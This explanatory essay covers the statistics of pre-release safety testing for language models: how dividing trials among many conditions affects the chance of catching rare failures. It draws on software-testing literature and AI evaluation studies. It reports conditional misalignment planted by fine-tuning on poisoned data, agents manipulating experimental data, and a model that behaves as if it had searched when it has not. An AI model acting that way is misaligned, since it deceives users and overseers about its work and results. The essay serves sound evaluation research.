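# Varied Test Conditions and the Detection of Rare Failures in AI Models

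## What is varied, what counts as a rare failure, and what a test is for

Before an AI company releases a language model, its staff and outside evaluators run the model many times and count how often it does something it should not, such as giving dangerous advice, falsifying data or deceiving the user. Each run takes computing time, and a person or a program has to grade the result, so the number of runs is limited. Testers can use them to repeat a few situations many times or to try many situations a few times each. If a failure occurs only in unusual situations, whether they find it can depend on this choice.

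In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) built a model that misbehaves in only a few kinds of situation. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on recipes, of which 20 percent were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. They then sampled 100 answers to each of a set of general questions and looked for "misaligned" answers, meaning harmful ones that go well beyond anything in the recipes. "How do I make a quick buck?" produced no misaligned answers, but the same question about the maritime industry produced them 4.3 percent of the time. The rate was 8.7 percent when a user mentioned feeling bored on a fishing trip, and zero when the boredom was on a road trip.

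Suppose the tester knows nothing about the recipes and has a list of 50 everyday questions, of which only the one about the fishing trip triggers bad answers. If the tester picks one question at random and runs it 1,000 times, the chance of picking the right one is 1 in 50, and repeating any of the other 49 will never reveal the failure. If the tester runs each question 20 times instead, the chance of seeing at least one bad answer is about 84 percent. However, the tester will typically see only one or two bad answers, too few to tell whether the model fails on that question 2 percent of the time or 30 percent. A tester who happened to use all 1,000 runs on the fishing trip question would know the failure rate to within about two percentage points.

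### Conditions, trials and rates

A condition is one setting in which a tester runs the model: a scenario, a prompt wording, a response format, a set of tools, a type of user, or a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation). A trial is one run under one condition, which the tester scores as a failure or not. The tester above has 1,000 trials and up to 50 conditions. A standardised design keeps the condition the same across trials, while a varied design deliberately changes it.

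The failure rate in a condition is the probability that a trial there is a failure: 8.7 percent for the fishing trip, and zero (or too little to show in 100 answers) for the road trip. The overall failure rate is the average over all conditions, with each weighted by how often it occurs:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here pᵢ is the failure rate in condition i and wᵢ is that condition's share of all trials or conversations, so the shares add up to 1. If the 50 questions are equally common, the overall rate is 8.7 percent divided by 50, or 0.17 percent. They will not be equally common in the deployment distribution, which is the mix of conditions that occur in actual use. If one conversation in 10,000 is about a bored user on a fishing trip, the same model's overall rate falls to about 0.9 per 100,000 conversations, which is 200 times lower.

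Software engineers used this weighted sum long before language models. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) assigns every possible input a probability of coming up in use, and calls the full set of these probabilities the operational profile. It defines a program's failure probability as the sum of the probabilities of all inputs on which the program fails. The programs it considers always return the same result for the same input, so each input can be labelled a failure or a success, and running it twice adds no information. A language model usually draws its answers partly at random, so it can fail on one run and pass on the next. Each condition then has a probability of failure, which repeated runs help to estimate.

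A rare failure is one whose overall rate is so low that a test of ordinary size may well show none. "Rare" therefore depends on the size of the test. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated the chance of seeing no failures on AdvBench, a widely used public set of 520 harmful requests. If the 520 trials are independent, the chance is 0.5 percent for a model that fails once in 100 trials and 59.4 percent for one that fails once in 1,000.

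Two very different models can share the same low overall rate. One fails with the same small probability everywhere. The other is sound in most conditions and fails often in a few, like the model trained on recipes. For the first it makes no difference where the trials go, so the case for varying conditions rests on how common the second kind is. Several recent measurements suggest that sharp differences between conditions are ordinary:

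- *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) had models check experimental data against statistical thresholds and write a report. Models cast as an assistant preparing a journal submission misbehaved in 66.7 percent of runs, often by manipulating the data. The same models, cast as an assistant preparing a grant renewal, did so in 4.5 percent.
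- In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure computer code and harmless chat. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 percent on ordinary questions, even with 90 percent insecure code in the mix. A system prompt that merely told the model to format its answer as a piece of Python code raised the figure to 25 percent.
- *AM-Bench* (2026) tested models acting as agents, that is, pursuing a goal with tools. Harmful conduct was near zero when the scenario contained neither a threat to the model or its goal nor an opportunity to act on it.

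These results show that changing the framing or format, without changing the task, can change a failure rate by a factor of ten or more. They don't show how much of real-world failure is concentrated in a few conditions, because the model trained on recipes and the one trained on insecure code were built for experiments, and the agent scenarios were written to provoke failures.

Kaur points out that a measured harm rate depends on the model, the way of provoking it, the scoring rule, the threat being considered and the sampling protocol, so a stricter grader produces a higher rate from an unchanged model. The rate also depends on whether conditions or trials are counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 described 328 prompts with five sampled responses to each, and four cases in which the model produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The test had 328 conditions and 1,640 trials,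 but the four cases are conditions, so readers cannot work out the failure rate per trial, which is what users experience, from the published figures. By Kaur's reckoning, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run only one trial.

### Three aims and their measures

Whether the tester with 1,000 trials should spread them depends on what the result is for. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, describes two "intertwined goals" of tests before release. One is to see how the model responds under stress, in situations that hardly ever occur in real traffic. The other is to characterise its misbehaviour, including how often it will happen in use. *ProEval* (2026) also treats finding failures and estimating performance as separate tasks. A test may also be meant to compare two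 models, which has its own requirements.

If the aim is to catch a failure, meaning to observe at least one in the whole test, success is measured by the probability of doing so, which is 2 percent for the concentrated test in the example and 84 percent for the spread one. One failure can be enough, because a harmful output that the tester can reproduce proves that the model is capable of it, however many other runs are clean. Frankl and colleagues had a reservation about this measure because it counts every failure equally, so a method can score well by finding trivial problems that users would almost never meet. They preferred to ask how reliable the program is after its developers have fixed whatever the test exposed.

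A test that estimates how often failures occur in use is judged by the error in its estimated rate. Part of that error is chance, which shrinks as the number of trials grows. For example, ten failures in 1,000 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. The rest comes from differences between the test and real use, and more trials don't reduce it. Williams and colleagues encountered both kinds of error when they forecast misbehaviour rates for GPT-5.4 and compared them with the rates observed after release. Their largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and found 35.2, and they traced the error mainly to a test environment that did not match the real one.

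A comparison of two models depends on its statistical power, the probability that the test detects a difference of a stated size between them. Of the three aims, this one needs the most trials. By Kaur's figures, 299 independent trials are enough to bring the chance of missing a 1-in-100 failure below 5 percent. Detecting that a second model fails half as often, with 80 percent power, takes about 3,679 trials per model. With 520 trials per model, a total close to the 1,000 in the example, a test has ample trials to catch the failure itself, but its power to detect the halving is 22.6 percent, so it would miss that difference more than three times in four.

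### Seeking failures and seeking confidence

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, distinguished the first two aims for ordinary software. A tester looking for failures does well to use the unusual inputs most likely to cause them, while a tester seeking confidence in a program's daily performance has to imitate typical use. The two sets of inputs should overlap little, because typical use seldom leads to the situations where a program fails. Frankl and colleagues later named the two activities debug testing and operational testing. In their account, the operational tester picks each input as often as users would, and so finds failures roughly in proportion to how much they reduce reliability. The debug tester ignores usage and picks inputs by intuition about where the faults are.

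A calculation from their paper shows why peculiar inputs are suited to finding failures. Suppose a program has a single fault, which users trigger with probability q per run and a debug tester triggers with probability d. The fault is still undiscovered after T tests with probability (1 − q)ᵀ under operational testing and (1 − d)ᵀ under debug testing, so debug testing is better exactly when d is larger than q. If the same budget allows fewer debug tests than operational tests, debug testing is still better as long as d times the number of debug tests exceeds q times the number of operational tests (for small d and q).

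In the fishing-trip example, q is about 0.9 in 100,000, so 1,000 ordinary conversations would expose the behaviour with a probability of less than 1 percent. A tester who suspected that maritime topics triggered the behaviour, and wrote questions that provoke it 5 percent of the time, would need only about 100 trials to be 99 percent sure of seeing it. If the tester suspected aviation instead, d might be zero, and debug testing would then be worse than sampling ordinary traffic. Red-teaming, the modern practice in which a group of evaluators attacks a model to find its worst behaviour, has the same weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that red teams adapt their inputs to the system they are testing but may miss important classes of risk, and that their findings vary with who is on the team and what instructions they have.

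Unusual inputs are a poor basis for estimating failure rates because nobody knows how often they occur in deployment. OpenAI keeps a set of "challenging prompts", real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced violent content that broke the rules on 16.9 percent of the challenging prompts for that category. Williams and colleagues found that the rate in actual use was 13.7 per 100,000 responses, more than 1,200 times lower. The challenging prompts were also a weak guide to which of two models was better. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models. The challenging prompts gave the right direction in 7 of these cases. Replaying a representative sample of past conversations with the new model, a modern form of operational testing, gave it in 12.

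The two kinds of testing are easiest to confuse when every test passes. Developers who have fixed every failure that their debugging tests exposed will see those tests pass, but Hamlet and Taylor warn that this justifies little confidence, because the tests were aimed at faults that are now gone. They calculated that being 99 percent sure that a program fails less than once in a million runs takes about 4.6 million successful runs on inputs drawn from typical use. Williams and colleagues similarly note that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. Debug testing may be the only practical way to find such a failure, but it cannot show that none remain.

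### The apparent trade-off

Holding conditions constant is most useful when the tester wants to compare models. Suppose two models are equally safe, but one is tested on the journal-submission scenario and the other on the grant renewal. The first will look fifteen times worse only because of the scenarios. Even with many scenarios, chance differences in which ones each model gets add noise that can hide a modest real difference between the models. Variation also leaves less evidence about each condition. With 20 trials in each of 50 conditions, a condition in which the model fails 2 percent of the time will show no failures about two-thirds of the time, and the tester will have 50 imprecise estimates instead of one precise one. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government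 bodies, accordingly lists comparability among its principles. The guide mainly concerns tests of capability, however, and it lets the strictness of standardisation depend on the purpose of the test.

But a test under constant conditions can give a precise answer that is true only under those conditions. A tester who ran the grant-renewal scenario 1,000 times would report a failure rate of 4.5 percent, give or take 1.3 points. That would be correct for this scenario, but it would not reveal the 66.7 percent failure rate in another. Running 10,000 more trials would only narrow the interval around 4.5 percent. Kaur makes the general point that, without some assumption linking the test conditions to those of actual use, a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use, because all the failures may lie in conditions that the test hardly covered. Comparisons between models have the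 same problem. *AM-Bench* found no two models with the same profile of weaknesses, so the model that looks safer in one scenario may look worse in another. Researchers who experiment on animals have had the same debate about standardised laboratories.

How much each complaint matters depends on the aim. Thinning worsens the estimate for each single condition, but none of the three aims strictly requires such an estimate. A tester who wants the overall failure rate pools all 1,000 trials, and a tester who wants to catch a failure needs only one failure, under any condition.

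## How the number of conditions changes the chance of missing a failure

A tester misses a failure only if it occurs in none of the trials. The chance of that depends on the overall failure rate and the number of trials. If the failure is more likely under some conditions than others, the chance also depends on how the tester divides the trials among conditions.

### Clean results from independent trials

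In the simplest case the trials are independent, and each fails with the same probability p whatever happened in the others. One trial is then clean with probability 1 − p, and all n are clean with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

This formula gives Kaur's figure of 59.4 percent for the chance that 520 trials all miss a 1-in-1,000 failure. At that failure rate, a tester needs about 2,995 trials to bring the chance of a miss below 5 percent.

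The formula also gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A tester who has seen no failures in n independent trials can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/n. For 520 trials, the exact limit is 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. For 2,100 trials, the size of the largest of the eight public test suites Kaur reviewed, it is 0.14 percent, or one in 701. So a developer who reports "no harmful outputs" after 520 trials has not ruled out a failure rate of one in 200 on such prompts.

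Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. She compares two hypotheses, that the model fails at some rate p and that it fails at half that rate. A clean result is more likely under the second, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence. For 520 clean trials and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should then give the higher one a probability of about 44 percent, down only slightly from 50 percent. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result lowers that probability to about 7 percent.

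Her figures for the number of clean trials that a tester needs, at four values of the higher rate, are as follows:

| Standard of evidence | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing the failure is below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of the higher rate fall to a half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Odds of the higher rate fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
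| Odds of the higher rate fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The row that applies depends on the stakes. A regulator needs the last row if they start from even odds that the model is unsafe and consider releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

The number of trials required in every row grows tenfold when the failure becomes ten times rarer. Any limit on the number of trials therefore implies a failure rate below which a clean test cannot meet the standard. With a limit of 100,000 trials and the weakest standard, which is halving the odds, that rate is about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur proves that below this rate no clean result from a test of feasible size is informative evidence of safety, "whatever its prompt diversity". She does not claim that any particular kind of harm is that rare, because the base rates are largely unmeasured.

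Varying the conditions can still help, because the theorem assumes independent trials that each fail with probability p, and a tester gets those by drawing a fresh condition at random for every trial. Varied conditions can therefore lower the chance of a miss to (1 − p)ⁿ but no further. To lower it more, the tester has to make each trial more likely to expose the failure, for example by using a stricter grader or more provocative prompts, or by sampling suspect kinds of conditions more heavily. In an illustrative case from Kaur, an attack would succeed 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time against an acceptable one. One failed attack would then be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure, at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

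### Conditions with different failure rates

Now suppose that the tester draws k conditions at random and runs m trials in each, so that n = km. In condition i, with failure rate pᵢ, all m trials are clean with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵐ. The tester doesn't know which conditions will come up, so the relevant quantity is the average of this probability over all the conditions that might, written E[(1 − pᵢ)ᵐ]. Since the k draws are independent, the chance of a miss is

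(E[(1 − pᵢ)ᵐ])ᵏ

Even with only two trials, using a different condition for each can lower the chance of missing a failure. Suppose half of all conditions never produce a failure and the other half produce one 40 percent of the time, for an overall rate of 20 percent. If the tester draws a new condition for each trial, the chance that neither trial fails is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. If both trials use the same condition, that chance is 100 percent in a failure-free condition and 36 percent in a failure-prone one, for an average of 68 percent. The second trial in the same condition is less likely to reveal a failure because a clean first trial lowers the probability that the condition is failure-prone from 50 to 37.5 percent. The second trial then has a 15 percent chance of failing, compared with 20 percent in a new condition.

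The general argument uses convexity. When m is greater than 1, the graph of xᵐ curves upward, and for any such curve the average of the function is at least as large as the function of the average (Jensen's inequality). It follows that

E[(1 − pᵢ)ᵐ] ≥ (1 − p)ᵐ

and, raising both sides to the power k, that the chance of a miss is at least (1 − p)ⁿ. The two are equal if m is 1 or if every condition has the same failure rate. A related inequality, Lyapunov's, shows that for a fixed total the chance of a miss never falls as m rises. So one trial in each of n conditions is the best arrangement on average, and a tester who halves the repeats to double the number of conditions never loses by it.

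The gain from testing more conditions depends on how concentrated the failures are. The next table gives the chance of catching a failure in 1,000 trials for three models, all with an overall failure rate of 0.2 percent. The first fails at that rate in every condition. The second fails 20 percent of the time in 1 percent of conditions and never in the rest. The third always fails in 0.2 percent of conditions and never in the rest.

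| Conditions × trials in each | Same rate everywhere | 1% of conditions fail 20% of the time | 0.2% of conditions always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 | 86% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 10 × 100 | 86% | 10% | 2% |
| 100 × 10 | 86% | 59% | 18% |
| 1,000 × 1 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

The expected number of failures is two in every cell of this table, but the arrangement of trials changes how the failures cluster. With the second model, a tester who puts all 1,000 trials in one condition will see about 200 failures one time in a hundred and none the other 99 times. A tester with 100 conditions has a 63 percent chance of including at least one bad condition, and ten trials in a bad condition have an 89 percent chance of exposing it. With 1,000 conditions, about ten will be bad, and each of those has a 20 percent chance of producing a failure in its single trial. The tester will see no failures about one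 time in seven.

These figures assume that testers draw conditions at random because they don't know where the failures are. A tester who knows of one bad condition should test that condition, since 20 trials in it have a 99 percent chance of producing a failure, which is a higher chance than 1,000 trials spread at random would give. Conditions picked for convenience may all come from one small part of the population, in which case their number overstates how much of the population the test covers.

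The comparison also depends on the thousandth condition coming from the same population as the first. People and models that write test scenarios may run out of realistic ideas, and their later scenarios may be too contrived to trigger a failure. If half of the 1,000 conditions were useless for this reason, the chance of catching the second model's failure would fall from 86 to 63 percent, barely better than with 100 good conditions and ten trials each. Finally, the table counts every trial as using the same resources, whether or not it needs a new condition.

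### Intra-cluster correlation and the design effect

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results of trials under the same condition are. For failures, it equals the variance of the failure rates across conditions divided by p(1 − p). It is 0 if all conditions have the same failure rate and 1 if each condition either always or never produces a failure. For the three models in the table, ρ is 0, about 0.2 and 1.

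The design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

is the factor by which this likeness inflates the variance of the estimated overall failure rate. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective number of trials, meaning the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise estimate. In Kaur's examples, ten trials per cluster with ρ at 0.1 give a design effect of 1.9, and 25 trials per cluster give 3.4. A test of 1,000 trials in 40 conditions would then be worth only about 294 independent ones. More repeats cannot make up for this indefinitely. As m grows, the effective number of trials approaches k/ρ, so 40 conditions with ρ at 0.1 are never worth more than 400 independent trials, even if the tester runs each one a million times.

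The effective number of trials gives only a rough estimate of the chance of catching a failure. With 100 conditions and ten trials in each, the second model in the table has a design effect of 2.8 and about 359 effective trials. Putting 359 into the formula for independent trials gives a 51 percent chance of catching the failure, but the correct figure is 59 percent. Kaur warns against this substitution and prefers a beta-binomial model, which directly describes how failure rates vary across clusters. Under both methods, any positive ρ makes a clean result more likely, and so less reassuring, for a given overall failure rate.

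The same arithmetic applies to prompts that differ only in wording. Kaur notes that benchmark prompts typically come from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases, and a model that refuses one member of a family will tend to refuse the others. Suppose 520 prompts consist of 52 templates in ten wordings each. If ρ within a template is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 274 independent prompts, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of roughly 1.1 percent instead of 0.57 percent. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 95, and the limit is over 3 percent. Some small changes do expose failures, though, as in the insecure-code experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, where a formatting instruction was enough to bring out the misaligned answers. Testers therefore have to measure whether a new wording acts as a new condition in practice, even though it is strictly always one.

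The effect of clustering varies widely between tests of ability. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the standard error of Anthropic models' average scores (the typical size of the chance error) with and without an allowance for clusters. In MGSM, which poses 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages each, the allowance raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. This is a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. In DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error tripled, which is a design effect of about nine. In RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth. There seems to be no standard value of ρ to use for a safety test, and Kaur found that almost no developer publishes one.

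### Prompts and responses in the Claude 2 model card

Claude 2's model card counts failures by prompt, and it reports four among 328 prompts with five responses each. By Kaur's calculation, this gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of prompts that produce a bad response. The rate per response could be quite different. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five bad responses, the total was between 4 and 20 out of 1,640, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent. That range exists because the number of bad responses per prompt is missing, and it doesn't yet account for chance.

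Even with the count published, the 1,640 responses would not be independent. According to the card, one of the four prompts caused trouble in about half of its sampled responses. If all four had that rate and the other 324 prompts never caused trouble, ρ would be about 0.5 and the design effect about 3, which leaves about 550 effective trials.

The figure of four also depends on the number of responses sampled per prompt. A prompt that draws a bad response 10 percent of the time has a 10 percent chance of being counted if the developer samples one response, a 41 percent chance with five and an over 99 percent chance with 50. Two developers with identical models would report different shares of bad prompts if one sampled more responses per prompt. But the expected rate of bad responses is the same however many responses the developer samples.

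### How much one prompt's result varies

Repeating a condition is useful only if the outcome varies between runs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often this happens for 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and a similar collection called HarmBench. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests received more than one label.

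Only some of those changes are between safe and unsafe answers. On average across the four models, 24.9 percent of requests changed label, but this fell to 11.4 percent when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. Some of the changes came from mixing temperatures. At the highest temperature alone, 13 to 24 percent of requests changed label within five runs, and 5 to 12 percent did at temperature zero, where a model is supposed to give the same answer every time. The grader caused some of these changes. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to 154 of the requests at temperature zero, but the grader labelled nine of those sets inconsistently. The models are also small by current standards, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones behave the same way.

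Roughly three-quarters of the requests got the same label in all 20 runs, so 19 of those runs added almost nothing. The other requests often needed only a few attempts to produce full compliance. Across the 454 combinations of model and request with at least one full compliance, a user would expect to get one within two attempts in the median case. These figures leave out most of the rarer failures, because a request that succeeds once in 100 attempts has only an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 runs.

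Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, because for Llama 3.1 8B a single answer matched the majority label only 92.5 percent of the time and three answers raised this to 95.1 percent. This is sensible advice for labeling each prompt correctly, but it works less well for finding rare failures. A request that produces harmful content in 2 runs out of 20 has a majority label of "refusal", so a single run that ends in a refusal counts as correct even though it missed the failure. Someone looking for such failures over the whole test would still do better to use the two extra runs on two new prompts, if those cost no more.

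Setting the temperature to zero can make results more stable without repeated runs. In Larsen's data, it raised the agreement of a single answer to 98.7 percent. But Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the model under test. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 1. The noise between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples, and repeating the questions can't reduce it. The danger is greater for rare failures. A condition that produces a harmful answer 20 percent of the time at the normal setting may never do so at temperature zero, so the tester would miss a failure that users will encounter.

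### When repeats are worth their cost

Repeated trials are the only way to answer questions about a single condition. A developer who has tried to fix a condition that used to fail 20 percent of the time can run it 20 times. If the fix had no effect, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one run would fail. Repeats are also necessary for estimating ρ. If every condition gets one trial and two of them fail, the tester can't tell whether the model fails occasionally under every condition or often under a few.

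The other reason to repeat trials is that a new condition can cost more than another trial. A new condition for an agent may need its own files, tools and grading rules, and someone has to check that it works, whereas another trial needs only computing time and grading. Suppose a new condition costs as much as 50 trials and the budget equals 1,000 trials. The tester could run 19 conditions with one trial each, which would have about a 4 percent chance of catching the second model's failure. Sixteen conditions with 12 trials each would cost about the same and have a 14 percent chance. The convexity argument still holds when the number of trials is fixed, but here using three fewer conditions leaves enough budget for 173 more trials.

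If the aim is to estimate the overall failure rate, survey statistics has a standard answer. Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the randomness of the model's answers. Repeats reduce only the second. In his example, with questions of evenly spread difficulty, answering every question twice cuts the variance by a third, four times by a half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Using twice as many questions would halve it straight away. In terms of ρ, the variance is proportional to

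[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] / k

Let C be the cost of adding a condition and c the cost of a trial, so that the whole test costs k(C + cm). For a given budget, the variance is then smallest when

m = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

With a cost ratio of 50 and ρ of 0.1, the best number of trials per condition is about 21. If ρ is 0.5, it falls to 7, because repeats are then more redundant. If a new condition costs no more than a trial, which is nearly true when a model writes the prompts, the best number is 3 for ρ of 0.1 and 1 for ρ of 0.5. The tester doesn't need to know ρ exactly. In the first case, anything between 10 and 50 trials per condition gives a variance within about 16 percent of the minimum, though a single trial per condition would give five times the minimum.

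Repeats are worth more when comparing two models on the same questions, because differences in question difficulty then largely cancel out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that randomness in the answers was usually the larger source of error in such comparisons. In simulations based on human ratings, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that a fixed budget could give more reliable comparisons with as many as 100 responses per item than with fewer responses on more items. Neither result concerns the chance of catching a rare failure.

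*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses one model to write scenarios meant to draw out a given behaviour in another. The user sets the number of runs and a "diversity" value, which determines how many of the scenarios are distinct. With 50 runs and a diversity of 0.2, Bloom writes ten distinct scenarios and four altered versions of each. If altered versions behave like repeats, this test has a 6.5 percent chance of catching the second model's failure, compared with 9.5 percent for 50 distinct scenarios. In either case, 50 runs are too few to reliably catch a failure this rare.

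Gupta and colleagues also ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scores varied little for scenarios that nearly always or nearly never drew out the behaviour, and most for those in between. They found the same pattern among altered versions of a single scenario. Part of this pattern is inevitable on a scale from 1 to 10, because an average near either end leaves little room for variation. Even so, if every scenario is run the same number of times, the repeats of the predictable ones will be largely wasted.

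A later version of the tool, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, has separate settings for the number of scenarios, variations on each scenario, and runs of each condition. Five scenarios plus two variations on each make 15 conditions, and running each condition five times makes 75 trials. By default, the software averages the scores from repeated runs, which is useful for estimating how often the behaviour occurs. Users can instead keep only the highest score, which is useful for finding failures, but the share of conditions that count as failures then rises with the number of runs, as with the Claude 2 prompts.

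## Dividing a budget among known kinds of conditions

The calculations so far assume that the tester draws conditions from one undivided pool. Testers can often sort conditions in advance, for example by language, by type of user or by the tools the model can use, and then decide how many trials to give each group. Software engineers call this partition testing and have compared it with random testing, in which the tester draws every input from the whole pool.

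*Proportional sampling strategy*, a research review by Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), traces the dispute to two textbooks. In 1978, Thayer and colleagues recommended random testing for the final testing of a program. A year later, Myers called it "probably the poorest" method of choosing tests. Most engineers intuitively agreed with Myers, because partition testing uses what the tester knows about the program and guarantees that every group is tested.

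Suppose that the tester has n trials and draws a new condition for each one. With random testing, the chance of catching at least one failure is, as before,

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With partition testing, the tester runs nᵢ trials in group i, where a randomly drawn condition leads to a failure with probability pᵢ. The chance of catching a failure is then

1 − ∏ (1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ

where ∏ means that the terms for all k groups are multiplied together. The comparison is fair if the nᵢ add up to n. The overall rate is still the weighted sum p = w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ, but wᵢ is now the share of all conditions that belong to group i.

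Partition testing can do better or worse than random testing. If a model's overall failure rate is 0.2 percent, 1,000 random trials have an 86 percent chance of catching at least one failure. Suppose the tester instead divides the conditions into two groups, one with 90 percent of them and one with 10 percent, and runs 500 trials in each. The chance rises to almost 100 percent if all the failures are in the smaller group, but falls to 67 percent if they are all in the larger one.

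### Simulations of random and partition testing

In 1984 Duran and Ntafos simulated programs whose inputs fell into 25 or 50 groups, with one test in each group. Each group had a 2 percent chance of failing almost always (at least 98 percent of the time) and otherwise failed less than 4.9 percent of the time. On average, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partitioned ones, even though these settings seem to favour partition testing, because one test is nearly certain to expose a group that almost always fails. Random testing was the better choice if dividing up the inputs took more effort than running seven extra tests.

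Hamlet and Taylor found this so counterintuitive that they repeated the simulation, varying the number of groups, the number of tests in each, the proportion of bad groups, and the failure rates in good and bad groups. Partition testing always did better, but not by much. With the original settings and 25 groups, for example, it caught a failure 68 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for random testing. They concluded that random testing was at least 80 percent as effective in every case, but their averages show a wider gap for one setting, in which bad groups failed at least 99 percent of the time and good ones at most 1 percent. Partition testing caught a failure in 49 percent of those runs and random testing in 34 percent, so random testing was about 70 percent as effective.

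They also worked out the largest possible advantage of partition testing in a simpler case, where all groups are the same size and get one test each. Partition testing does best if all the failures are in one group and every input in that group fails, because it is then certain to catch a failure. With many groups, the same number of random tests would miss that group about 37 percent of the time, so random testing is always at least about 63 percent as effective in this case. The advantage is usually far smaller for rare failures. If 1 in 10,000 inputs fails overall, the two methods are practically equal with 50 groups, and random testing is still 95 percent as effective with 1,000, so a tester would need thousands of groups to gain much.

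The results changed when Hamlet and Taylor made the failure-prone groups rare in use. As they strengthened the link between a high failure rate and a low chance of being drawn, the success rate of random testing fell from 58 to about 48 percent, while that of partition testing stayed near 70 percent for most settings. They then took this to an extreme with "hidden" groups, which random tests almost never reach. Their figures correspond to 25 groups with one test each, of which 20 are hidden, and an overall failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Random testing with 25 tests would catch a failure 0.025 percent of the time. The results for partition testing depend on the failure rate in the hidden groups:

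| Failure rate in each hidden group | Chance that partition testing catches a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 88% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
| 0 | 0.005% |

Partition testing is about 700 times as likely as random testing to catch a failure if hidden groups fail once in 100 tests, but only a fifth as likely if they never fail, because the tester has then used 20 of the 25 tests on groups with no failures. The two methods are equally likely to catch a failure when the hidden groups fail at the same rate as the program as a whole.

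Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing is better only because it puts more tests where failures are likely. Duran and Ntafos had instead attributed its advantage to homogeneous groups, in which all inputs succeed or all fail. Hamlet and Taylor tested this explanation by letting the failure rates of bad hidden groups range from 20 to 100 percent instead of 90 to 100 percent. This lowered the effectiveness of partition testing by at most 22 percent. A few groups with failure rates far above average were more useful than many nearly homogeneous ones with ordinary rates.

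Their practical advice was "suspicion testing", which means testing the parts of a program that are likely to be faulty more heavily than the rest. The parts they suspect include routines written by the least experienced programmer, routines that have failed before, and routines that make a designer uneasy. For language models, the equivalent would be conditions in which earlier versions misbehaved, or topics that appeared in questionable training data.

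### Allocation in proportion to group size

A tester with no reason to suspect one group more than another can make the groups the same size and run the same number of tests on each. Weyuker and Jeng proved in 1991 that partition testing done this way is never worse than random testing, wherever the failures are. The two methods are equal if the failures are also spread evenly over the groups.

Real groups are seldom the same size. Chen and Yu extended the result to groups of any size by giving each group a share of the tests equal to its share of the inputs, a method they called proportional sampling. For a language model, the inputs correspond to the conditions from which a random test would draw, so a group with 5 percent of those conditions would get 50 of 1,000 trials.

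This follows from a well-known inequality. With nᵢ = wᵢn, the chance of missing every failure is

[∏ (1 − pᵢ)^wᵢ]ⁿ

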